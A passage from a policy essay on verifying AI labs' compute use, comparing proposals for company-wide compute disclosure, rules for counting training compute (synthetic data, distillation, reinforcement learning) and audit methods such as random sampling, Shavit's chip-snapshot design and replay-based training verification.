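In a second example, for a lab that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20 per cent and serving customers 51 per cent.

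In the third step, the lab would publish a report, perhaps every two weeks. Along with the percentages, the report would include the lab's method, the rates it used to convert between chips, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be picked, so that outsiders could judge the classification without seeing the whole database. Dean and Larsen want labs to face a penalty for lying in the report. They would start by including it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law.

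Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give labs strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their knowledge, but Dean and Larsen worry most about labs using outside compute or classifying capabilities work as something else, both of which can happen without any intent to deceive. They also admit they have no precise definition of capabilities work.

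Company-wide percentages don't replace a report on each run. At a lab with the equivalent of a million H100s, a run on 16,384 of them, as large as Llama's and nearly four times the European threshold, would occupy 1.6 per cent of the chips. It would be counted within the 64 per cent for capabilities work, and even if the lab left it out, the gap would be smaller than the error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve. The database behind the percentages would be far more useful for checking a threshold, because it should contain an entry for every job in the run. A regulator who wanted both the percentages and the size of individual runs would need access to the database, or a rule that the lab must also publish the size of its largest runs.

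### Floors and voluntary disclosure

Dean and Larsen's system measures how a lab uses its compute, but a government would still have to decide how much of each use to allow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out about a week after the open letter, proposes specific shares. After a possible temporary pause, labs would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. Under this proposal, the lab in Dean and Larsen's first example would have to cut its capabilities work by more than 90 per cent.

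Auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee would check that compute listed as serving customers was used for that. They would also check that the lab wasn't buying AI-generated data from outside or training on its customers' data, since either would let it turn outside use into progress on its own models. For the safety share, AI Futures Project tries to avoid Dean and Larsen's problem of definition by requiring the lab to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit.

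A lab forced to publish its experiments may keep its best methods out of them, making the safety research less informative about its most advanced models. AI Futures Project admits this, calls the proposals tentative, and suggests starting with a floor of about 5 per cent.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends measuring almost the same thing but setting a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal research and development. Under a percentage rule, a lab could buy more chips, serve more customers and increase its research in proportion, but serving more customers would not raise a hard cap. However, an auditor checking a cap would have to establish the absolute amount of compute, so an undeclared data centre would matter even more.

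The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, wants labs to publish similar figures voluntarily. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, it asks them to disclose how they divide their compute between the original training run, reinforcement learning, other later training, research such as generating synthetic data, and commercial use. This split is closer than Dean and Larsen's to what is needed to calculate total training compute. But the think tank would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. Each lab could decide what to publish and when, and no auditor would have a legal right to check it. Voluntary figures may be good enough for researchers who study trends in AI, but they are a poor basis for enforcing a threshold because a lab with something to hide could publish nothing.

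Set side by side, the main proposals ask for quite different things:

| Proposal | Who reports | Unit | How often | Who checks | Weakness the authors admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Cloud providers | Customer | When a customer looks high-risk | Commerce Department | Splitting work between providers |
| Heim and colleagues | Cloud providers, including in-house ones | Customer and workload | On request, or when data conflict | The provider, then the regulator | Disguised workloads; confidentiality |
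| Scher and colleagues | Chip owners and anyone training above 10^22 FLOP | Cluster and run | Continuous monitoring | Coalition inspectors; the US and China separately | Leaks, cost, authoritarian risk |
| Dean and Larsen | Labs | Whole company | Every two weeks | Outside auditor | Misclassified work; outside compute |
| AI Futures Project | Labs | Whole company | Ongoing access for auditors | Outside or government auditors | Published safety work may be less relevant |
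| Institute for Progress | Labs, voluntarily | Whole company, by task | Up to the lab | Outside experts who read the figures | Some breakthroughs too sensitive to publish |

### How sure would an auditor have to be?

Verifying a lab's report could take an auditor anything from an afternoon with a spreadsheet to months inside a data centre. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, and sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It covers safety and security across the whole company, including models that a lab uses only internally. It recommends AAL-1, the first level, as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs.

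How the scale would apply to compute is a matter of judgement, but the claims fall into a fairly natural order of difficulty. AAL-1 might support the claim that a declared figure follows from the records the lab handed over. At AAL-2, an auditor might also confirm that those records agree with others the lab didn't prepare for the audit, such as the original job logs and the cloud provider's bills. A breakdown of a company's whole compute could plausibly fall under AAL-3, since the auditor would have to be confident that nothing large was missing from the database. The hardest claim to support, that a lab has no undeclared run anywhere even if it is trying to hide one, would belong at AAL-4. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would depend on that claim.

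If this is roughly right, the level recommended for the most advanced labs would cover a declared run's figure but not a company-wide total. The higher levels also need technical work before anyone can use them. So a government that wanted to start soon would do better to ask for reports on runs and treat company-wide figures as informative but not yet proven.

### Confidentiality, cost and misuse

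Labs have good reason to worry about these reports, because a rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a lab divides its compute, and more from the code and datasets in Dean and Larsen's database. The proposals differ in how they would protect this information. Egan and Heim rely on billing data, which the provider already has. Heim and colleagues hope that special features of newer chips will one day let a lab prove facts about a run without revealing anything else. Dean and Larsen would publish only totals and samples, and AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to redact sensitive details.

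The Institute for Progress argues that most frontier labs in the United States and China already know the general technical facts, so publishing them would change little. It accepts that figures for a particular company are more sensitive, but thinks the public interest in automated AI research outweighs this. It would make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign labs don't know about. The claim that labs already know the facts is persuasive for industry-wide trends but weaker for a fortnightly breakdown of one lab's work, because competitors might infer from a sudden change that a big run had begun. A confidential report to the regulator would avoid most of that risk, but outsiders couldn't check it.

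Banking is a discouraging precedent on cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. They reply that banks have millions of customers to check, while only a few cloud providers can support a frontier run and only a few customers want one. They expect most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, leaving few doubtful cases. Their argument holds while the threshold stays near the frontier. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips would cover far more people, and they don't deny that it would be expensive.

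A government might also use its access against a company it disliked, a worry made plausible by the nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models. AI Futures Project replies that a compute rule applies equally to every frontier lab, and so gives officials less room for malice than a system in which experts judge how risky each lab is. But officials would still have to decide which projects count as capabilities work, and they could be stricter with one lab than another. A rule that counted only operations would leave them less to judge. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of government overreach and would limit reporting to the few companies that use compute on a frontier scale. The Institute for Progress goes furthest in avoiding the problem by proposing no reporting duty, but officials then couldn't use one to catch a false figure.

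## How is training compute counted, and where is the count open to choice?

Even if a rule counts only operations, someone has to decide which ones belong to a model. Before and after the main training run, a lab trains small experimental versions, abandons some of them, uses older models to generate training text, and tunes the trained model. Two people working from the same accurate logs can reach different totals if only one includes the experiments. Even if they include the same operations, their totals can differ because estimates based on parameter count rarely match estimates based on hardware use exactly.

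The AI Act offers only a broad principle for what counts as training compute. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers computation meant to make a model more capable before its release. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

### Four sets of counting rules

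The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this principle into a working rule. A lab must count all computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's summary, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind labs and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

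Erben and colleagues start from almost the same test but reach a narrower count. They include an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They leave out work whose results another lab could reuse for a different model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, published recommendations for counting training compute in 2024. According to Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, the Forum would count only end-to-end training, leave out recomputation and discarded branches, and let the calculation vary with context.

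Casper and his co-authors propose nearly the opposite. The first of their seven principles is to count everything technical that a developer spends on the project. Two others exempt open resources that the developer got for free and work done only to reduce risks to society. The remaining four allow reasonable estimates, require an itemised report that an auditor can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates to the rules.

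### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material that another model wrote. Erben and colleagues would count the operations used to train on it but not those used to produce it. They compare synthetic data to text written by people, which a lab can store, sell or reuse. They also note that the compute used to produce it is hard to determine, because the text looks the same whether a lab kept the best of ten answers or one of a hundred. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many of them closed systems with undisclosed compute.

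These are good reasons to expect errors in the count, but they don't justify recording zero when the lab ran the generating model on its own chips and has the logs. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their advice fits poorly with Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Erben and colleagues count the teacher's compute differently depending on the form of those outputs. If the outputs are probabilities for each possible next word, they count the compute used to run the teacher but not the compute used to train it. If the outputs are text that the lab could reuse, they count neither.

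The Commission is stricter, in that a distilled model's count also includes the original model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This makes it harder for a lab to keep a very capable small model below the threshold, but a lab that distils one model into five would apparently count the original model's compute five times.

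Casper and colleagues use the Chinese lab DeepSeek to show what a narrow count can leave out. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that V3 had partly learned from. DeepSeek was reporting a cost and had no threshold to avoid, but counting compute the same way would also produce a low figure.

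### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at a task can take far more computation than training the model on them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the parameter updates would leave out more than 99 per cent of that computation.

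Erben and colleagues count both parts because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would have been of little use in training another model. This is one of the clearer cases, and it has become more important. They put Llama 3.1 405B's supervised fine-tuning at about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute, but cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of R1's compute on post-training.

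### Discarded branches and recomputation

Labs often train several versions of a model and keep one. Erben and colleagues don't count the rejected versions, which they regard as contributing to general knowledge in the field. Casper and colleagues do count them, because choosing the best of several attempts is part of how the lab got a good model. Casper and colleagues accept that the boundary of what to count is unclear, since basic research may help several models at once.

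Chips need intermediate results from the forward pass, in which the model makes its guess, to work out how to adjust the parameters. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, so a lab may delete some and recompute them later. Recomputing the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter to the usual six. A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the standard formula would then have required the chips to perform about 5.1 × 10^25.

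Whether the hardware method counts repeated computation depends on how utilisation is defined. Erben and colleagues say that hardware estimates typically capture all computation. But the measure they define, model FLOP utilisation, is based on how many tokens the chips process per second, so it excludes repeated work. A measure based on the operations the chips performed would include it, so two labs using the same hardware formula could report figures that differ by a third.

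Casper and colleagues warn that the Forum's exclusions would let developers strategically omit large parts of their work. A lab that wanted to report less compute could shift effort into exempt activities. They were criticizing the Forum's guidelines, the only public ones they knew of, but the criticism applies equally to the exclusions for synthetic data and discarded branches that Erben and colleagues later proposed.

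Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work from the compute count. Erben and colleagues advise against any such exemption because training that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require the lab to justify each exemption it claims in a form that an auditor can check.

### Merged and modified models

A lab can also build a model from existing ones. If it fine-tunes three copies of one base model and averages their parameters, Erben and colleagues count the base model's training compute once and add the compute from the three rounds of fine-tuning. If the base took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each round of fine-tuning took 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold.

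For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, however, they count only the largest component. Combining ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would still count as 10^25 FLOP, rather than 10^26. They reason that the combined model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They admit that a lab could hide compute this way and say they would reconsider if evidence of it appeared. That seems too lax, since a regulator that asked only for the largest figure would be unlikely to see such evidence.

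The count for a fine-tuned model can also depend on who trained the original. Casper and colleagues let a developer fine-tune someone else's open model without counting the compute used to train it. They suggest that a developer should still count the compute for a model it recently released itself, perhaps within six months, so that a lab can't publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the count.

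In Europe, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would stay below that threshold. A company that exceeded it would have duties only for its own changes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains.

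The table sets the four approaches side by side. "Probably" marks a result that follows from the Commission's general test.

| Item | Commission guidelines | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues summarise it | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Counted | Not counted if reusable | Apparently not counted | Counted |
| Teacher model in distillation | Original model's compute counted | Running it counted in some cases; training it not | Apparently not counted | Counted, unless free and open |
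| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted, including the model's attempts | No specific rule given | Counted |
| Discarded branches | Probably not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Recomputation | Depends on the method of estimation | Depends on the method of estimation | Not counted | Counted |
| Merged models | Probably counted | Shared base once, plus later training; largest part only for some designs | No specific rule given | Counted, unless free and open |
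| Fine-tuning an existing model | Counted; another company becomes a provider above one-third | Counted, but small items may go untracked | No specific rule given | New work counted; others' open models free |

### How precise must the figure be?

Labs that agree on what to count can still report different totals. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission accepts any estimation method accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A lab that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate.

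Erben and colleagues would require both a hardware and a parameter estimate. Across 23 models, they found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would combine the estimates using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. But the model guidance at the end of their study recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. With estimates of 0.72 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just over 10^25 and the harmonic mean is about 0.95 × 10^25. A regulator would have to choose one of the means before any lab reported.

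They also suggest that a lab needn't track minor items in detail if together they make up less than 20 per cent of its training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so small errors hardly matter. That is true for most models, but not for those near a threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a lab that used 1.2 × 10^25 in total could leave out 19 per cent and report 0.97 × 10^25.

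### One model, two totals

A hypothetical model has 500 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. The lab also distilled the model from a larger teacher built for that purpose, generated some of its own data and dropped several early versions. All figures below are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
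|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Training the teacher | – | 2.1 |
| Running the teacher | – | 0.3 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | 1.0 |
| Discarded branches | – | 1.2 |
| Recomputation | – | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **8.0** | **13.0** |

Under the narrow rule the model used 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and under the broad rule 1.3 × 10^26. The choice of rule determines whether the law covers the model in California, New York or Illinois, but not in Europe, where the threshold is so much lower that both counts exceed it.

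The teacher's training is the only disputed item that would by itself put the total over the American threshold, bringing it to 10.1, just above the limit. If the estimate left out recomputation, the total would be at most 8.3 under the rules of Erben and colleagues and about 11.4 under the Commission's treatment of teachers and synthetic data.

California's definition covers later training but doesn't mention teacher models, synthetic data or discarded versions. A lab could therefore reasonably argue that its total was 8.0 and that it had nothing to report, while the Attorney General could reasonably argue that the total should be 10.1. They could disagree in this way even if the lab's logs were accurate. With an itemised report of the kind Casper and colleagues want, they could at least see which line they disagreed about.

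### Gaps in the legal definitions

Pistillo and Villalobos sort techniques that can give a lab a more capable model without a matching rise in the compute that the law counts into four categories. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, so some of their American examples are out of date, but most of the problems they describe remain.

The simplest choice is whether to count fine-tuning. The executive order didn't specify whether later training counted, so a lab could have trained a model to just under the threshold and then continued under another name. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. They get this figure from published data on how prediction error falls as compute rises. Error varies by about 1 per cent between similar runs, so they look for an improvement of 2 per cent, which takes 14.4 per cent more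 compute. Three American states now count later training without a minimum. The 15 per cent minimum would exempt small modifications, but it is based on general prediction error, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 1 per cent or less of the original compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos's second category, model reuse, includes distillation and two related methods in which an already trained model helps train a new one. They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten. They suggest that a regulator could cover the new model whenever the older one is above the threshold, even if the lab never released the older one. Alternatively, they suggest dividing the threshold by ten for models trained this way, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe.

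It seems better to cover any student model distilled from a large teacher, because an auditor can establish how much compute went into the teacher. The tenfold reduction in compute is an upper estimate, based partly on small language models and game-playing systems. In one cited set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a factor of only 2.5.

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger result. In published experiments, this took 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. If a law counted the two stages separately, each could fall below the threshold while the total exceeded it. The European rule probably adds them, because it refers to cumulative compute, but it makes no allowance for the saving. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models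 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in Europe, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to be cautious. This has the same drawback as dividing by ten, because the right reduction depends on the method and nobody has measured it well for frontier models.

The last gap in the count is inference compute, which is used to answer requests after training. A model can often give better answers with more compute per request, for example by producing many candidate answers and choosing one. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP but run at 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as 10^26 FLOP.

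This would be difficult to apply, as they partly concede. The exchange rate differs between tasks, with mathematics and coding following another pattern, and there could be hundreds of models to watch. A lab could also change the compute per request after release, which might move the same model above or below the threshold without further training. Erben and colleagues count inference only when it forms part of training, because ordinary inference happens after the developer has finished its work. That keeps the measure usable, but a training threshold will then underrate models that depend heavily on inference compute.

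### When does a lab know?

In Europe, a lab has two weeks to give notice once it knows that its model will cross the threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it. Recital 112 of the Act assumes that labs can know before training ends, because they have to allocate the chips in advance, but it doesn't specify exactly when they know.

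Erben and colleagues divide development into stages. A lab plans its infrastructure three to twelve months before the main run, when it has a rough idea of the model's size. It settles the design one to three months before the run, then runs small experiments two to six weeks before to predict how the full model will behave. In the last days or weeks, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips. It knows the exact compute total only at the end of training.

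One proposal is for labs to notify officials when they commit resources to pre-training. By then, a lab has a reliable estimate of the compute it will use and can supply the details an official needs to check it, and most of the computation hasn't happened yet. Officials would have longer to prepare if they were notified earlier, but the plan could still change a good deal. Waiting longer would make the estimate more accurate, but the lab would already have spent much of the money.

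How much warning this gives is less certain. The study puts the commitment "days to 2 weeks" before training in one place, and one to three weeks or three to four weeks before it elsewhere. If a lab commits its chips one week before training starts, the two-week deadline falls a week after the start. Erben and colleagues recommend further notices after training and when the model is final, because the lab can report little in the first notice about what the model will be able to do. Notifying early also makes it harder for the lab to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, since it has no model to test yet and could only compare the design with existing models.

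The counting rule also affects when a lab knows it will cross the threshold. Suppose the lab with the invented model finished its teacher, synthetic data and discarded versions before the main run. Under the broad rule, it would start that run with 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP already counted, and would know when it committed the chips that pre-training would take the total past 10^26. Under the narrow rule, it would expect to finish at 8 × 10^25 and not need to notify. If it decided months later to add 2.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it would cross the threshold long after committing to pre-training.

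When later work adds to a model's original training, Erben and colleagues would require notice once the lab is reasonably certain that the two together will exceed the threshold. Some labs may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model with no clear start or finish. Notice would then be due when the lab commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. Regulators would have to define that period and decide how firm a lab's plans must be before it counts as knowing that it will cross the threshold.

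## What can an audit detect, and how reliably?

An audit of training compute can test whether a declared run used the amount of compute the lab reported, or whether the lab has a large run that it never declared. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" broadly enough to cover both, to mean one party's ability to attest to what another has done. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an audit finds a violation that exists, and it affects deterrence as much as the chance of an audit does. We should expect d to be much higher for declared runs than for undeclared ones.

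### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare the hardware estimate of training compute with the parameter estimate. The two often differ even when a lab reports honestly, so the comparison could expose a lab that understated its training tokens by a factor of three, but probably not one that slightly understated its total compute to get below a threshold. A lab that supplies all the inputs can also choose them so that the two estimates match.

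Even one outside record can be enough to show which side of a threshold a run is on, if the run isn't close to it. Suppose an auditor has only a cloud provider's bill for 16,384 H100s over 67 days, about what Llama 3.1 405B needed. At peak speed, those chips could perform 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. Utilisation normally falls between 20 and 60 per cent, so a run that occupied all of them probably used between 1.9 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Though wide, that range lies entirely above the European threshold and below the American one. If the bill covered only 22 days, the range would be 0.6 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the auditor would need the lab's own logs of training speed to tell which side of the European threshold the run was on.

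### Accounting for every chip-hour

A lab could report its main run accurately but leave out a second run on the same chips. To look for one, an auditor multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period and checks that the jobs and idle time in the logs add up to that total. Any shortfall is the most chip time the lab could have left out of the logs.

Suppose a lab has 20,000 H100s. The chips provide 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the logs account for 41 million. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so the remaining 2.2 million aren't enough for a run above the European threshold. This method is much weaker at a larger lab. A million H100s provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and an unlogged 1 per cent would be enough for three such runs.

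Complete logs can still be wrong if the lab has labelled a training job as something else. Power use is a partial check. If a site draws its full load while its logs list the chips as idle, the logs are false. But chips also draw power when they run models for customers, so for most entries the auditor has to look at the job itself.

Dean and Larsen's proposed disclosure scheme depends on a log of this kind. They estimate that added measures could limit the scheme's error to about 6 per cent. This estimate assumes complete logs, correctly sorted entries and an outside auditor, and it depends most on the added measures. They also expect public disclosure to make labs check themselves, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't publishing something false.

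Six per cent of the work a million H100s do in 90 days is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of that would be enough for an undeclared training run at nearly twice the European threshold.

### How many records should an auditor check?

Nobody can examine every job at a large lab, so auditors take samples. If a fraction f of the items is false and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is

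1 − (1 − f)^n

If a share f of the items is false, each random check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a sound item, and the auditor finds nothing only if that happens in all n checks. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 5 per cent of the items are false, 59 checks give the auditor about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If only 1 per cent are false, the same chance takes 299 checks. The total number of items hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, which makes sampling attractive at a big lab.

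The formula assumes that every item has the same chance of selection and that the lab can't influence the choice. If the lab picks the files, or if the auditor looks only at January when the false entries are in March, 59 checks may have no chance of finding anything.

A random sample of entries can also be very unlikely to include an undeclared run. If the run is a single entry among 10,000, a sample of 59 would include it 0.6 per cent of the time. The auditor can instead select entries in proportion to their chip-hours, so that a job with 5 per cent of the chip-hours has a 5 per cent chance of selection on each draw. Dean and Larsen would use this method to choose the 30 or so non-capabilities projects that a lab describes in public. If mislabelled projects made up 5 per cent of the non-capabilities compute, 30 draws would include at least one about 79 per cent of the time, though readers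 would still have to recognise it from a short description.

The formula also leaves out the chance that an auditor checks a false item and fails to recognise it. If the auditor recognises a false item only half the time, 59 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of success, and it takes 119 to get back to 95 per cent. Even 119 checks are enough only if the misses are independent. If the lab can fake records in a way that passes the auditor's test every time, more tests of the same kind won't help.

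### Shavit's design

Shavit's 2023 design tries to give inspectors a random sample that the lab can't tamper with, and a test that is hard to fool. In detail, it works as follows:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each advanced chip.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The lab stores the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short code computed from the copy, which would no longer match if anyone changed the copy.
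3. The lab's transcript of each run contains the settings, the training data in order, and complete copies of the model saved along the way. The inspectors get hashes of all this.
4. The inspectors choose chips at random from the directory. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and read the hashes it recorded.
5. For each hash, the lab must produce the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run it came from.
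6. The inspectors replay a few short segments of that run. They load one saved copy of the model, repeat the training steps that followed, and see whether they end up close to the next saved copy.

If the transcript passes, the inspectors can use it to work out how much compute the run used. The snapshots have to come at random times because a lab that knew the schedule could swap in a different model just beforehand. The inspectors replay only segments because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware differences would gradually make the two runs diverge. The replay would take place on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so that the inspectors never see the lab's data.

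Shavit uses the same sampling idea to calculate how many chips to inspect. Snapshots from before a run crosses the threshold are not evidence of a violation, so Shavit considers a run of at least twice the threshold and counts only the part after the crossing. With a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP, a lab with 100,000 H100s would need about 3,800 of them at full speed to perform another 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips would hold at least one, so roughly 3.6 per cent of the lab's chips would carry evidence. Inspecting about 63 random chips a month would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip with evidence. Shavit puts the total at 771 inspections a year. For a threshold slightly above 10^26 FLOP, 60 a year would be enough.

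Shavit estimates that monitoring the whole world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 inspections a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

A run just above the threshold is much harder to catch, because it leaves few snapshots from after it crossed. Inspectors could aim to catch runs at half the threshold instead, but they would have to inspect roughly twice as many chips.

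The bigger problem is that a lab might fake the transcript. Shavit takes the replay test from research on "proof of learning", in which someone who trained a model uses the training history to prove it. Other researchers had already found fakes that could pass the original test. Detecting fakes is also harder in Shavit's setting, because the lab knows the true history and might spend more than the original run cost to invent another.

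Shavit suggests several defences. The lab could submit hashes of its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know what parameters will result. Every run could start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, so that a lab couldn't present one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Advance hashes don't fit reinforcement learning well, which takes a growing share of compute, because the model generates its training data as it goes.

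Shavit's design would also exempt some chips from the logging, because firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the lab lets inspectors monitor.

### From design to working system

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since described a working version of the replay step, built for a different customer: an organisation that pays an outside company to post-train a model and wants to know whether the company did the work as ordered. The customer first publishes the starting model, the data and the settings. The company trains the model, saves its state at intervals, and posts a hash of those states on a blockchain, where the hash can't be changed later. After the hash is posted, a public random number determines which intervals a committee will replay.

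Honest runs of the same computation give slightly different results on different chips, so the committee has to allow for some difference. It compares gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter during training, and rejects an interval if they differ by more than a limit set from earlier honest runs on a variety of hardware.

Su and colleagues calibrated the limit on ten kinds of graphics processor and tested language, vision and image-generation models. They tried four kinds of shortcut or tampering, such as skipping part of the data or calculating at lower precision, and an attack designed specifically to defeat the check, but none succeeded. The older proof-of-learning test failed against the tailored attack in at least one setting. Verification added 14.3 per cent to the computation, and saving the model every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of almost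 2,000.

This is progress on one of Shavit's open problems, but it falls well short of an audit of a frontier lab. The language model used to measure false alarms had 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The customer sets the whole task in advance, and the system doesn't keep the data private when the committee replays an interval, which a frontier lab would be unlikely to accept.

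Most of the cheating OVIG caught also involved doing less work than declared, whereas a compute regulator is concerned about labs that do more than they declare in order to stay below a threshold. Replay should expose extra training steps inside a sampled interval, but it would not detect a separate run or compute used before the declared starting point. Shavit's rule about random starting numbers would help detect the earlier compute, and chip-hour accounts would help detect separate runs.

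OVIG's tests also measured the rate of false alarms, which proposals for compute audits usually lack. With the strictest limit, up to 0.43 per cent of honest intervals failed. That is low for a single check, but an honest company that faced 59 independent checks would fail at least one about 23 per cent of the time, and under OVIG's rules it loses the payment after one failure. Su and colleagues would use a looser limit in practice. When they applied limits calibrated under one set of conditions to another, the average rate was 0.055 per cent, which would produce a false alarm in about 3 per cent of audits of 59 checks. The highest rate was 1.1 per cent, after a change of dataset. A regulator could avoid many false alarms by repeating a failed check on other hardware before accusing anyone.

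Verification on this scale is still at the research stage. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, came after the open letter of July 2026 and still recommended that the US government speed up the development of verification technology.

### Looking for undeclared runs

None of these checks helps if the run used chips that the auditor doesn't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to find unauthorised data centres or training runs. Five don't need the suspected country's permission: satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A national regulator could also use most of these against a company.

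Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, including specialised cooling equipment. Infrared images can reveal the heat from a large cluster even when the building looks ordinary. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what countries tell it and to plan inspections. Electricity data roughly indicates a site's computing capacity, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Customs and banking records can reveal that someone has bought more chips than any declared site needs.

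Each method can miss sites. Owners can conceal a site or disguise it as another kind of facility, buy through shell companies, or spread their chips over several smaller places. Wasil and colleagues hope that one method will catch a site that another misses. That is plausible for a cluster that draws tens of megawatts, because it needs land, power, cooling and a lot of money. They don't estimate the combined chance of detection, and nobody could do so with much confidence, because the number of hidden sites is unknown.

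These methods are also better at detecting data centres than training runs. From above, a building full of chips looks the same whether they are training a model or serving customers. Wasil and colleagues think that even on-site inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect an unauthorised run. Satellite images therefore add little when a lab's data centres are already publicly known. The regulator still needs to find out what the chips did, and if the lab rents them, the cloud provider has some of that information.

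### Detecting compute structuring

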